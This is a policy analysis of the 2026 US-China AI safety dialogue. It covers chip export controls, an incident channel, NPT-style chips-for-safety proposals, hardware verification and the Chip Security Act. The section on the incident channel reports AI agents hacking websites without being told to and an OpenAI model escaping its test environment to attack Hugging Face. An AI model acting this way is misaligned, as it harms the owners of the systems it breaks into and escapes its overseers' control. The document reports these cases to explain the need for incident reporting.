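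On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also said he wanted to sell China only "older chips". Public accounts of Shenzhen describe the leaders' conversation, not a working session of the AI Dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials exchanged testing methods, as Bessent had promised.

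### What the incident channel could do

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. It would mainly help stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. AI agents, which carry out tasks online by themselves, have already broken into systems without being told to. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Graylin and colleagues describe a case in which an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to defend itself after an American model refused to help.

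If the target had been a Chinese power company, its engineers would have seen an intrusion from American servers, with little evidence that it was unintended. With a working channel, Washington could quickly tell Beijing which company's agent was responsible and whether the company had stopped it. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe this, since a government behind a deliberate attack would say the same. Technical records that Chinese engineers could compare with their own would make the explanation more convincing.

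The governments have not published a definition of an incident or said who will answer the calls. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same Straits Times article, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. A narrow definition might leave out a serious case, and a broad one could produce so many reports that officials stop reading them.

Speakers at a session in Shanghai in July proposed basing this on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union made to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. An AI version would need an agreed list of incident types, a standard report form and thresholds for urgency. Chip controls are not much of an obstacle, because neither government would have to share a model or trust the other's intentions. Each would, however, need its companies to report accidents promptly.

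### What the sequence shows about chip controls

| Date and place | Result for AI safety | Chip controls at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Exchange of views | 2022 and 2023 rules in force; China reportedly asked for their removal |
| November 2024, Lima | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons | Same rules; memory limits followed in December |
| 2025 | No second round | H20 licence requirement from April; affiliates rule issued, then suspended |
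| May 2026, Beijing | Agreement to resume | Limited H200 sales permitted since January |
| September 2026, New York and Washington | First exchange under Trump; AI Dialogue and incident channel agreed | Security-related controls off the table |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Leaders endorse human control; Trump announces "joint guardrails" | Rule on rented chips announced three days earlier |

Every meeting took place while the main chip controls were in force, which is evidence against the claim that the controls prevent safety talks. The resumption in 2026 is weaker evidence, because Washington had by then suspended its affiliates rule and offered the H200. The Shenzhen meeting is stronger evidence, because the leaders discussed AI safety even though the United States had just imposed a major new restriction and China had threatened to retaliate. However, Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit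 at which they met and had good reasons not to spoil it, and China could still retaliate later.

The controls may still limit what the talks can achieve. So far the governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans in charge, none of which requires either side to give up much. Fudan University calls chips the most practical and easily checked test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. If Chinese negotiators share that view, they may keep attending the talks but refuse anything that would require real trust.

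### Distrust and the charge of containment

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the export controls "an act of aggression" in an interview that Domino Theory cites. Graylin's Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate on safety but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. The timing of the November rule probably added to their doubts, since China's Commerce Ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two leaders.

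Some evidence suggests that Beijing also sees American safety proposals as a form of containment. On 30 August 2026, three weeks before the New York talks, the social media account Yuyuantantian published a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". The account is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV and often signals official thinking, Bloomberg reports. However, the post is not a statement of the government's position.

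According to the post, the United States would have to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussions. All parties would also have to jointly distinguish real security threats from "mere technological competition". The writers described American proposals for control as an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies.

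China went to the New York talks anyway, without any public announcement that Washington had met these terms. The conditions may have been a bargaining position, or Beijing may not have considered the talks substantive. Either way, the post did not reliably predict whether China would attend. As Bloomberg reports them, the conditions concerned who writes the rules and whether those rules also bind American companies. They did not include access to chips, so removing the chip controls would not have met them.

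American officials have given Beijing other reasons for suspicion. Bessent said in May that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who defended the dialogue as a way to see where Chinese AI was going and to understand its vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That is a sensible reason for Washington to talk, but a Chinese official who read it would have good cause to say little about how China's labs test their models.

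The controls therefore probably add to the distrust, but they are one of several causes. Anthropic's refusal to share Mythos and the accusations of distillation would remain even if the United States lifted all its chip export controls.

### Safety testing with fewer chips

Several Chinese contacts told Graylin that if safety were a real American priority, Washington would let China have more computing power, because labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners. The argument is reasonable in principle. A lab that cannot serve all its customers may not want to reserve chips for tests that earn nothing. Its engineers also have to spend time adapting its software to Chinese chips, and some of them could have been testing models instead.

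Basic testing, however, takes little computation compared with training. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, generating a million test answers of 10,000 tokens each would take about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.02 per cent of the computation used to train it. Chips work less efficiently when they generate text, so the share of chip time might be ten times higher, but still small. Some other safety research, such as retraining a model repeatedly to see whether its safeguards survive, takes more computation. A chip shortage could hold back that research, but it does not explain a failure to run basic tests.

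Labs' priorities seem to matter more than their access to chips. Graylin found that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules they already find burdensome, not as a research goal of their own. With more chips, they would probably build larger models and serve more customers first. Plentiful computing power does not guarantee safety, as the OpenAI incidents show. Nobody has published figures on how much computation Chinese labs use for safety tests, so it is impossible to check whether that amount fell as the controls tightened.

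Chinese regulators have focused on whether models produce politically forbidden content. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials have often used it to mean public order. Graylin therefore expects Beijing to show little support for proposals about AI escaping human control, and more for proposals about criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Bessent's emphasis on non-state actors fits that view.

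Outside the labs, Chinese safety research has grown quickly. Triolo, a co-author of the same report, describes a network of specialised organisations instead of a single national institute:

| Organisation | Main role in AI safety |
|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests models and agents; runs OpenCompass, a system covering hundreds of benchmarks |
| Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University | Develops evaluation standards and ways for countries to cooperate |
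| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Studies catastrophic risks and the autonomy of AI agents |
| CAICT and TC260 | Write technical standards |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Links Chinese safety organisations and represents them abroad |

Triolo thinks this network is becoming a serious partner for foreign safety institutes. He was impressed that Xi discussed AI safety in his July speech in Shanghai, and quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that the passage "could have been written by me". Triolo's view is compatible with Graylin's less optimistic account if the research institutes have moved ahead of the labs and regulators.

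The network's main weakness would affect the exchange on testing that Bessent wants. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has perhaps the best technical skills for the work, but there is little public evidence that it can demand access to companies' models before release. It also develops its own models, so a company such as Alibaba might not want to give it an unreleased one. China could share testing methods with the United States now, but it would have trouble promising that an independent body had applied them to every leading Chinese model. Beijing could fix that with a domestic law, regardless of US policy on chip exports.

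### Whether a lead makes room for caution

Supporters of the controls argue that the controls improve safety by protecting the American lead. They say a large enough lead lets American companies delay a dangerous model for more testing without being overtaken, and gives China more to gain from an agreement. On 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic published a paper on this lead, "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership". According to Fudan University's summary, the company argued that advanced chips remain essential for training frontier models. It also warned that Chinese labs could use rented chips, distillation and gaps in the controls to come within a few months of American models.

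Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It competes with Chinese labs and does not sell its models in China, so tighter controls would weaken its rivals at little cost to itself. Still, the evidence on rented chips supports much of the warning. But a critic quoted by Domino Theory objects that safety talks become harder when a strategy publicly describes Chinese progress as dependent on "illicit extraction, loopholes, and authoritarian ambition".

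Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that China wanted to discuss guardrails for the same reason. In November he called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chan offers some support for the claim that the lead makes talks possible, saying that Trump's confidence in the American position "gives him more leeway" to approve them.

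There is less evidence that the lead has made American policy more cautious. After the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Two months later he announced joint guardrails, though the lead had not changed much, so it seems that a belief in being ahead can support either decision.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that leads in AI disappear too quickly to justify giving up safety rules for speed, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months. The gap has since lasted longer than those figures suggested. Private tests still put Chinese models at least six months behind, which would be enough time for a few extra months of testing. But an American company's closest competitors are mostly other American companies. If Anthropic spent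 six months on tests because Moonshot was six months behind, OpenAI or Google might release a similar model in the first month. The national lead therefore allows time for extra testing only if all the leading American companies slow down together.

Bessent's claim about China's motives is harder to assess. China was behind when it came to Geneva and asked for relief from the controls, which suggests that the controls gave Washington leverage. Fear of American models may also have helped restart the talks, since concern about AI risks rose in both governments after Anthropic announced Mythos. But by September 2026 China was no longer asking for relief in the AI talks, which Chan attributes to greater confidence, not greater worry. Bessent's view implies that China will lose interest in guardrails as it catches up, while Chan's implies that progress at Huawei will make chips less of a distraction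 and the safety talks easier.

### What the talks have left out

As far as published accounts show, the 2026 talks have set no limits on how powerful a model may be or how much computation its training may use, and have produced no method for checking whether either country keeps its promises. Before the New York meeting, Triolo hoped that officials might at least agree on what counts as a frontier model, but neither government has announced a definition. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

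The focus on terrorists and criminals also leaves out the two governments' own hacking, such as the reported American use of Mythos and the campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The human-control commitment that Bessent described covers only "major" military operations, so it might not apply when an intelligence agency breaks into a network. The leaders have also not announced any agreement on access to models.

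The criminals Bessent has in mind can download open-weight models, including those from China's best-known labs. The public accounts do not address how this affects the aim of keeping strong models away from non-state actors. A serious agreement would eventually need a rule on when a model is too dangerous to publish. Such a rule would be awkward for Beijing, which presents open models as its gift to developing countries, and for American companies that publish model weights. China might also suspect that the rule was meant to stop its models from spreading, especially if Washington proposed it while tightening chip export controls.

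## Proposals to exchange chip access for safety commitments

The government talks have so far treated chips and AI safety as separate issues. Several researchers have proposed linking the two, so that a country would receive advanced chips if it accepted safety rules and let outsiders check that it followed them. They usually model this exchange on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties.

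### What the nuclear treaty exchanges

Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament and not to pass the weapons on. Suppliers may export nuclear material and processing equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to detect diversion to weapons.

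The comparison with AI chips holds best for supply. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each civilian item on the nuclear suppliers' joint control list has six to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Large data centres, like uranium enrichment plants, are also expensive, power-hungry and hard to hide.

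The comparison with nuclear fuel fails because inspectors can't tell civilian from military use by examining a chip. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons need about 90 per cent, and an inspector can measure the difference. An H100 can analyse scans for a hospital and then run calculations for a weapons laboratory without any change to the chip. To distinguish these uses, inspectors would need to know what the chip is calculating, which its owner usually wants to keep secret.

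China belongs to the NPT as a recognised nuclear power, but in a chip agreement run by today's suppliers it would be among the countries that have to qualify for access. Belfield concedes that such an agreement could be criticised, like the NPT, for unfairly dividing countries into those that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not.

### Chips for countries that regulate AI

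Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, countries that produce advanced chips would export large numbers of the newest ones only to countries that regulate their leading AI developers to an agreed standard. A government might have to require risk assessments before the largest training runs, protection of model weights against theft, and independent tests before release. It would also have to track its chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set the standard and check compliance. It would start by examining documents and monitoring remotely, and later visit data centres. A country that broke the rules would get no new chips until it complied again.

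This penalty depends on chips becoming outdated. Belfield argues that stockpiles are of little use because a country has to keep buying new generations to compete at the frontier. China's experience suggests the penalty would work slowly, since DeepSeek trained a competitive model on H800s more than a year after the United States banned their sale. The penalty would also weaken as Huawei's output grew.

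Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies than include China, because of general hostility, China's objections to the export controls and fears of espionage. But the agreement would give China a way to earn access by showing that its AI development was safe. Under the present rules, a Chinese lab cannot improve its chances of access by testing its models more carefully, because the conditions for H200 sales concern who uses the chips and how many China gets.

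### A ban on the largest training runs

A much more drastic proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would stop progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. The limits depend on how much computation a training run takes:

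| Operations used in training | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | no approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| More than 10²⁴ | banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the limit. The draft would also ban research into better training methods, because these let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a training run just below the limit would produce a model that would have needed about 8 × 10²⁵ operations at the start, more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

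Every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored building. By comparison, the American rule on rented chips applies from 758 H100s. Governments would have 120 days to submit a register of these chips and would update it every 90 days. In return, members could buy AI chips from each other with a presumption of approval, while non-members would face a presumption of denial. Chipmaking machines would be harder to get, because a country could use them to build up a chip industry and then leave the agreement. Each sale of these machines would need the consent of an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China.

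A technical body would coordinate the checks, and American and Chinese intelligence agencies would make their own. A member that suspected another of breaking the treaty could request a surprise inspection, and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council would decide by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Either could also block a formal finding that it had broken the treaty, which could lead to sanctions or the loss of chips.

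The draft therefore also lets a member act alone on credible evidence, if necessary by sabotaging or bombing data centres. Such a threat between two nuclear powers is either hard to believe or very dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

### How inspectors could check chips

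Both designs rely on checks at very different stages of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) similarly concludes that most methods need years of research, but that physical access to data centres can often take their place.

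| Check | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | who should have each chip | possible now, if companies report |
| Timed signals | roughly where a chip is | demonstrated, but vulnerable to a state that can extract a chip's secret key |
| Cloud companies' records | who used how many chips, and for how long | usable now |
| Patterns in power use and network traffic | whether chips are training a model | works with cooperative owners; untested against deliberate disguise |
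| Repeating part of a declared job | whether the owner's records are true | needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Counters inside the chip | how many operations it has performed | research; up to four years to develop and four more to spread |
| Visits and cameras | how many chips are present and whether they leave | usable now, if the host allows it |

Under a chip register, each chip would get an identification number at the factory, and every seller would report who received it. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would have to explain. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. These reports would miss Huawei's chips and the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already moved. An agreement that included China would need Huawei and SMIC to report too. Scher and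 Thiergart note that export controls make verification easier by keeping chips in fewer countries. But the controls also encourage China to build its own supply chain, which no foreign register would cover.

The next step is to check that a chip is where the register puts it. Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur. A trusted server in Singapore sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the time the exchange takes limits how far away it can be. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

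maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. It can't be in Hainan, in the far south of China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, or in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600. An owner can delay the answer but cannot make light travel faster, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but not nearer. A slow answer doesn't prove smuggling, because a busy network can also cause one. Papers supporting these checks, including the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, therefore propose using a dozen or more servers in different places. For chips near China, the servers have to be close by. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the border, so a server there could rule out China only if the answer came within about a millisecond.

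Response times differ enough between locations to measure easily. A chip in China would take tens of milliseconds longer to answer than one in Europe, though Belfield puts the difference at a few microseconds. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s.

The main weakness is that someone could extract the secret key and install it in a computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would then answer in place of a chip in Shenzhen. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that the method also reveals little while a chip is in a warehouse or on a ship. It suggests using timed signals as a first test and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but an owner could fake them with AI.

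Verifying how a chip is used takes more than knowing its location. Its owner could keep a record of every job and let inspectors confirm a sample by rerunning parts of those jobs. For example, 1,000 H100s provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 700,000, the other 20,000 would allow about 2.8 × 10²² operations at 40 per cent of the chips' peak 16-bit speed. That is nearly three times the amount that would need approval under the superintelligence draft, but only 3 per cent of the amount it would ban. An owner would need almost three years of unaccounted chip-hours at this rate to complete a banned run in this data centre. Combining chip-hours from many data centres would be faster, and better methods of training across distant sites are making that easier.

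Scher and Thiergart consider limits on network connections especially promising. Training needs far more traffic between chips than answering users does, so engineers could connect 128 chips to each other with fast links but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still serve users but would be of little use in a large training run. Belfield suggests exporting chips with restricted links to countries that could not otherwise buy them. The American limit of 2022 was a weak version of this idea, and DeepSeek could work around it because the H800's links were still fast. A much stricter limit would be harder to overcome, but inspectors would have to check that nobody had rewired the racks.

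Inspectors can already count chips, compare serial numbers with a register and install cameras. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find undeclared data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but would struggle to find groups of fewer than 100. Their proposed limit of 16 would therefore be hard to enforce. American companies may object to inspectors, as well as Beijing. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

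### The Chip Security Act and the fear of back doors

The United States may soon require some of these checks on its own. The Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach to the defence bill, would make exporters verify that AI chips have not been diverted. The original Senate text, which the US Congress published in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks. The version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) allowed a year. It let the department choose among methods including timed signals, on-site audits and statements from trusted operators, with different requirements for different regions and companies. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, much like the register in the first stage of Belfield's plan.

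In March 2026 the chip industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could comply, though they never put this in writing (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026). Eastland reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

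Chinese officials have reason to suspect that such features are back doors, and their regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 because of this suspicion. A location check can be harmless, since it only requires the chip to answer a signal. But Nvidia writes the chip's internal software and is subject to American law, so a Chinese buyer would have to trust that the software did nothing else and that no later update would change it. American proposals make the software harder to trust. Belfield describes chips that need regular permission from outside and slow down or stop without it. Foster plans to propose next year that advanced chips be required to verify a licence before connecting.

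The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which would let an outsider turn off a chip. This overstates the June text, which says only that the act does not direct the department to require them. Some American critics also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the plan to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access. An AT&T researcher found a major flaw in that chip in 1994.

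A joint agreement could reduce the suspicion by letting Chinese engineers examine the software and run some of the servers. Scher and colleagues also mention kill switches that would let the United States and China each shut down the other's chips. This would make the arrangement equal, but in a crisis both governments might fear losing their data centres at the same time.

### Who delivers first

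Even perfect verification would not settle which country should deliver first. Both might gain from the exchange, but neither can be sure that the other will complete it, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Suppose the United States offers China 120,000 H200s if China admits inspectors to its largest data centres for three years. If the chips arrive first, China can expel the inspectors a month later and keep the chips, because the United States cannot recall them. If the inspectors arrive first, the United States can learn where China's computing power is and how its labs use it, then cancel the sale, and China cannot take that knowledge back.

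Renting the chips instead of selling them would shift some of the risk from the United States to China. If the 120,000 chips are in Malaysia, Washington can let Chinese companies use them before the first inspection, because it can have them cut off later. Beijing would then have to worry that its companies could lose access in the middle of a training run, a reasonable fear given the November rule on rented chips. The United States therefore has reason to prefer renting out the chips and holding inspections first, while China has reason to prefer owning the chips and receiving them at the start.

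Splitting the exchange into stages would limit how much each side could lose if the other broke the agreement. The United States could deliver 10,000 chips every three months, each time after a successful inspection. If China expelled the inspectors after the third delivery, it would keep 30,000 chips instead of the full 120,000. If Washington stopped deliveries, China could end the inspections, having revealed only part of what it had agreed to show. After the last delivery, however, China would have nothing more to gain by cooperating. Belfield's point about ageing chips suggests keeping the agreement open-ended and offering newer chips as the old ones lose value.

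The 2025 truce over rare earths and the affiliates rule avoided much of this problem because each government could reimpose its restrictions. Exchanging rented chips for continuing inspections would also be partly reversible, although the inspectors would keep what they had already learned.

The superintelligence draft is meant to allow even chips that have already been sold to be recalled. A country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving and hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking machines. But a government that has decided to leave may have little reason to comply. North Korea left the NPT and tested a nuclear weapon despite the threat of sanctions, and sanctions would be much harder to impose on China or the United States.

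### Would this be equal access?

If China could join the Secure Chips Agreement on the same terms as other countries, its access to chips would depend on how it regulated AI. That could meet much of its demand to buy chips without discrimination. But if the United States and its allies wrote the standards without China, as Belfield expects, the agreement would not give China the equal say in the rules that it demands. It might also strengthen Beijing's suspicion that American safety rules are a form of containment.

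The superintelligence draft would give China far more power over the rules, including a veto equal to America's. China could buy chips from other members, but the United States could still block its purchases of chipmaking machines. China would also have to stop training models as large as those it already makes. American companies would face the same limit, so China would be treated equally, but it would have far less freedom to develop AI than its diplomats claim as a right. Most other countries would have no vote on the council, which conflicts with China's argument that every nation should have an equal say.

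Neither design would require an American company to serve Chinese users. Belfield's proposed agency would promote wider access to AI and its benefits, but it would not give Chinese users a right to use Claude or GPT.

Existing methods would allow a smaller exchange. BIS has to decide which Chinese companies may rent computing power above its new limit, and it could license larger amounts for those that let an independent body test their models before release. The data centre's owner would know where the chips were, keep records of their use and be able to cut off a company that broke its promise. Companies such as Moonshot, which depends heavily on rented chips, might well accept. For Beijing it would be a poor substitute for equal access, because Washington would set the conditions and could withdraw access to the chips at any time.
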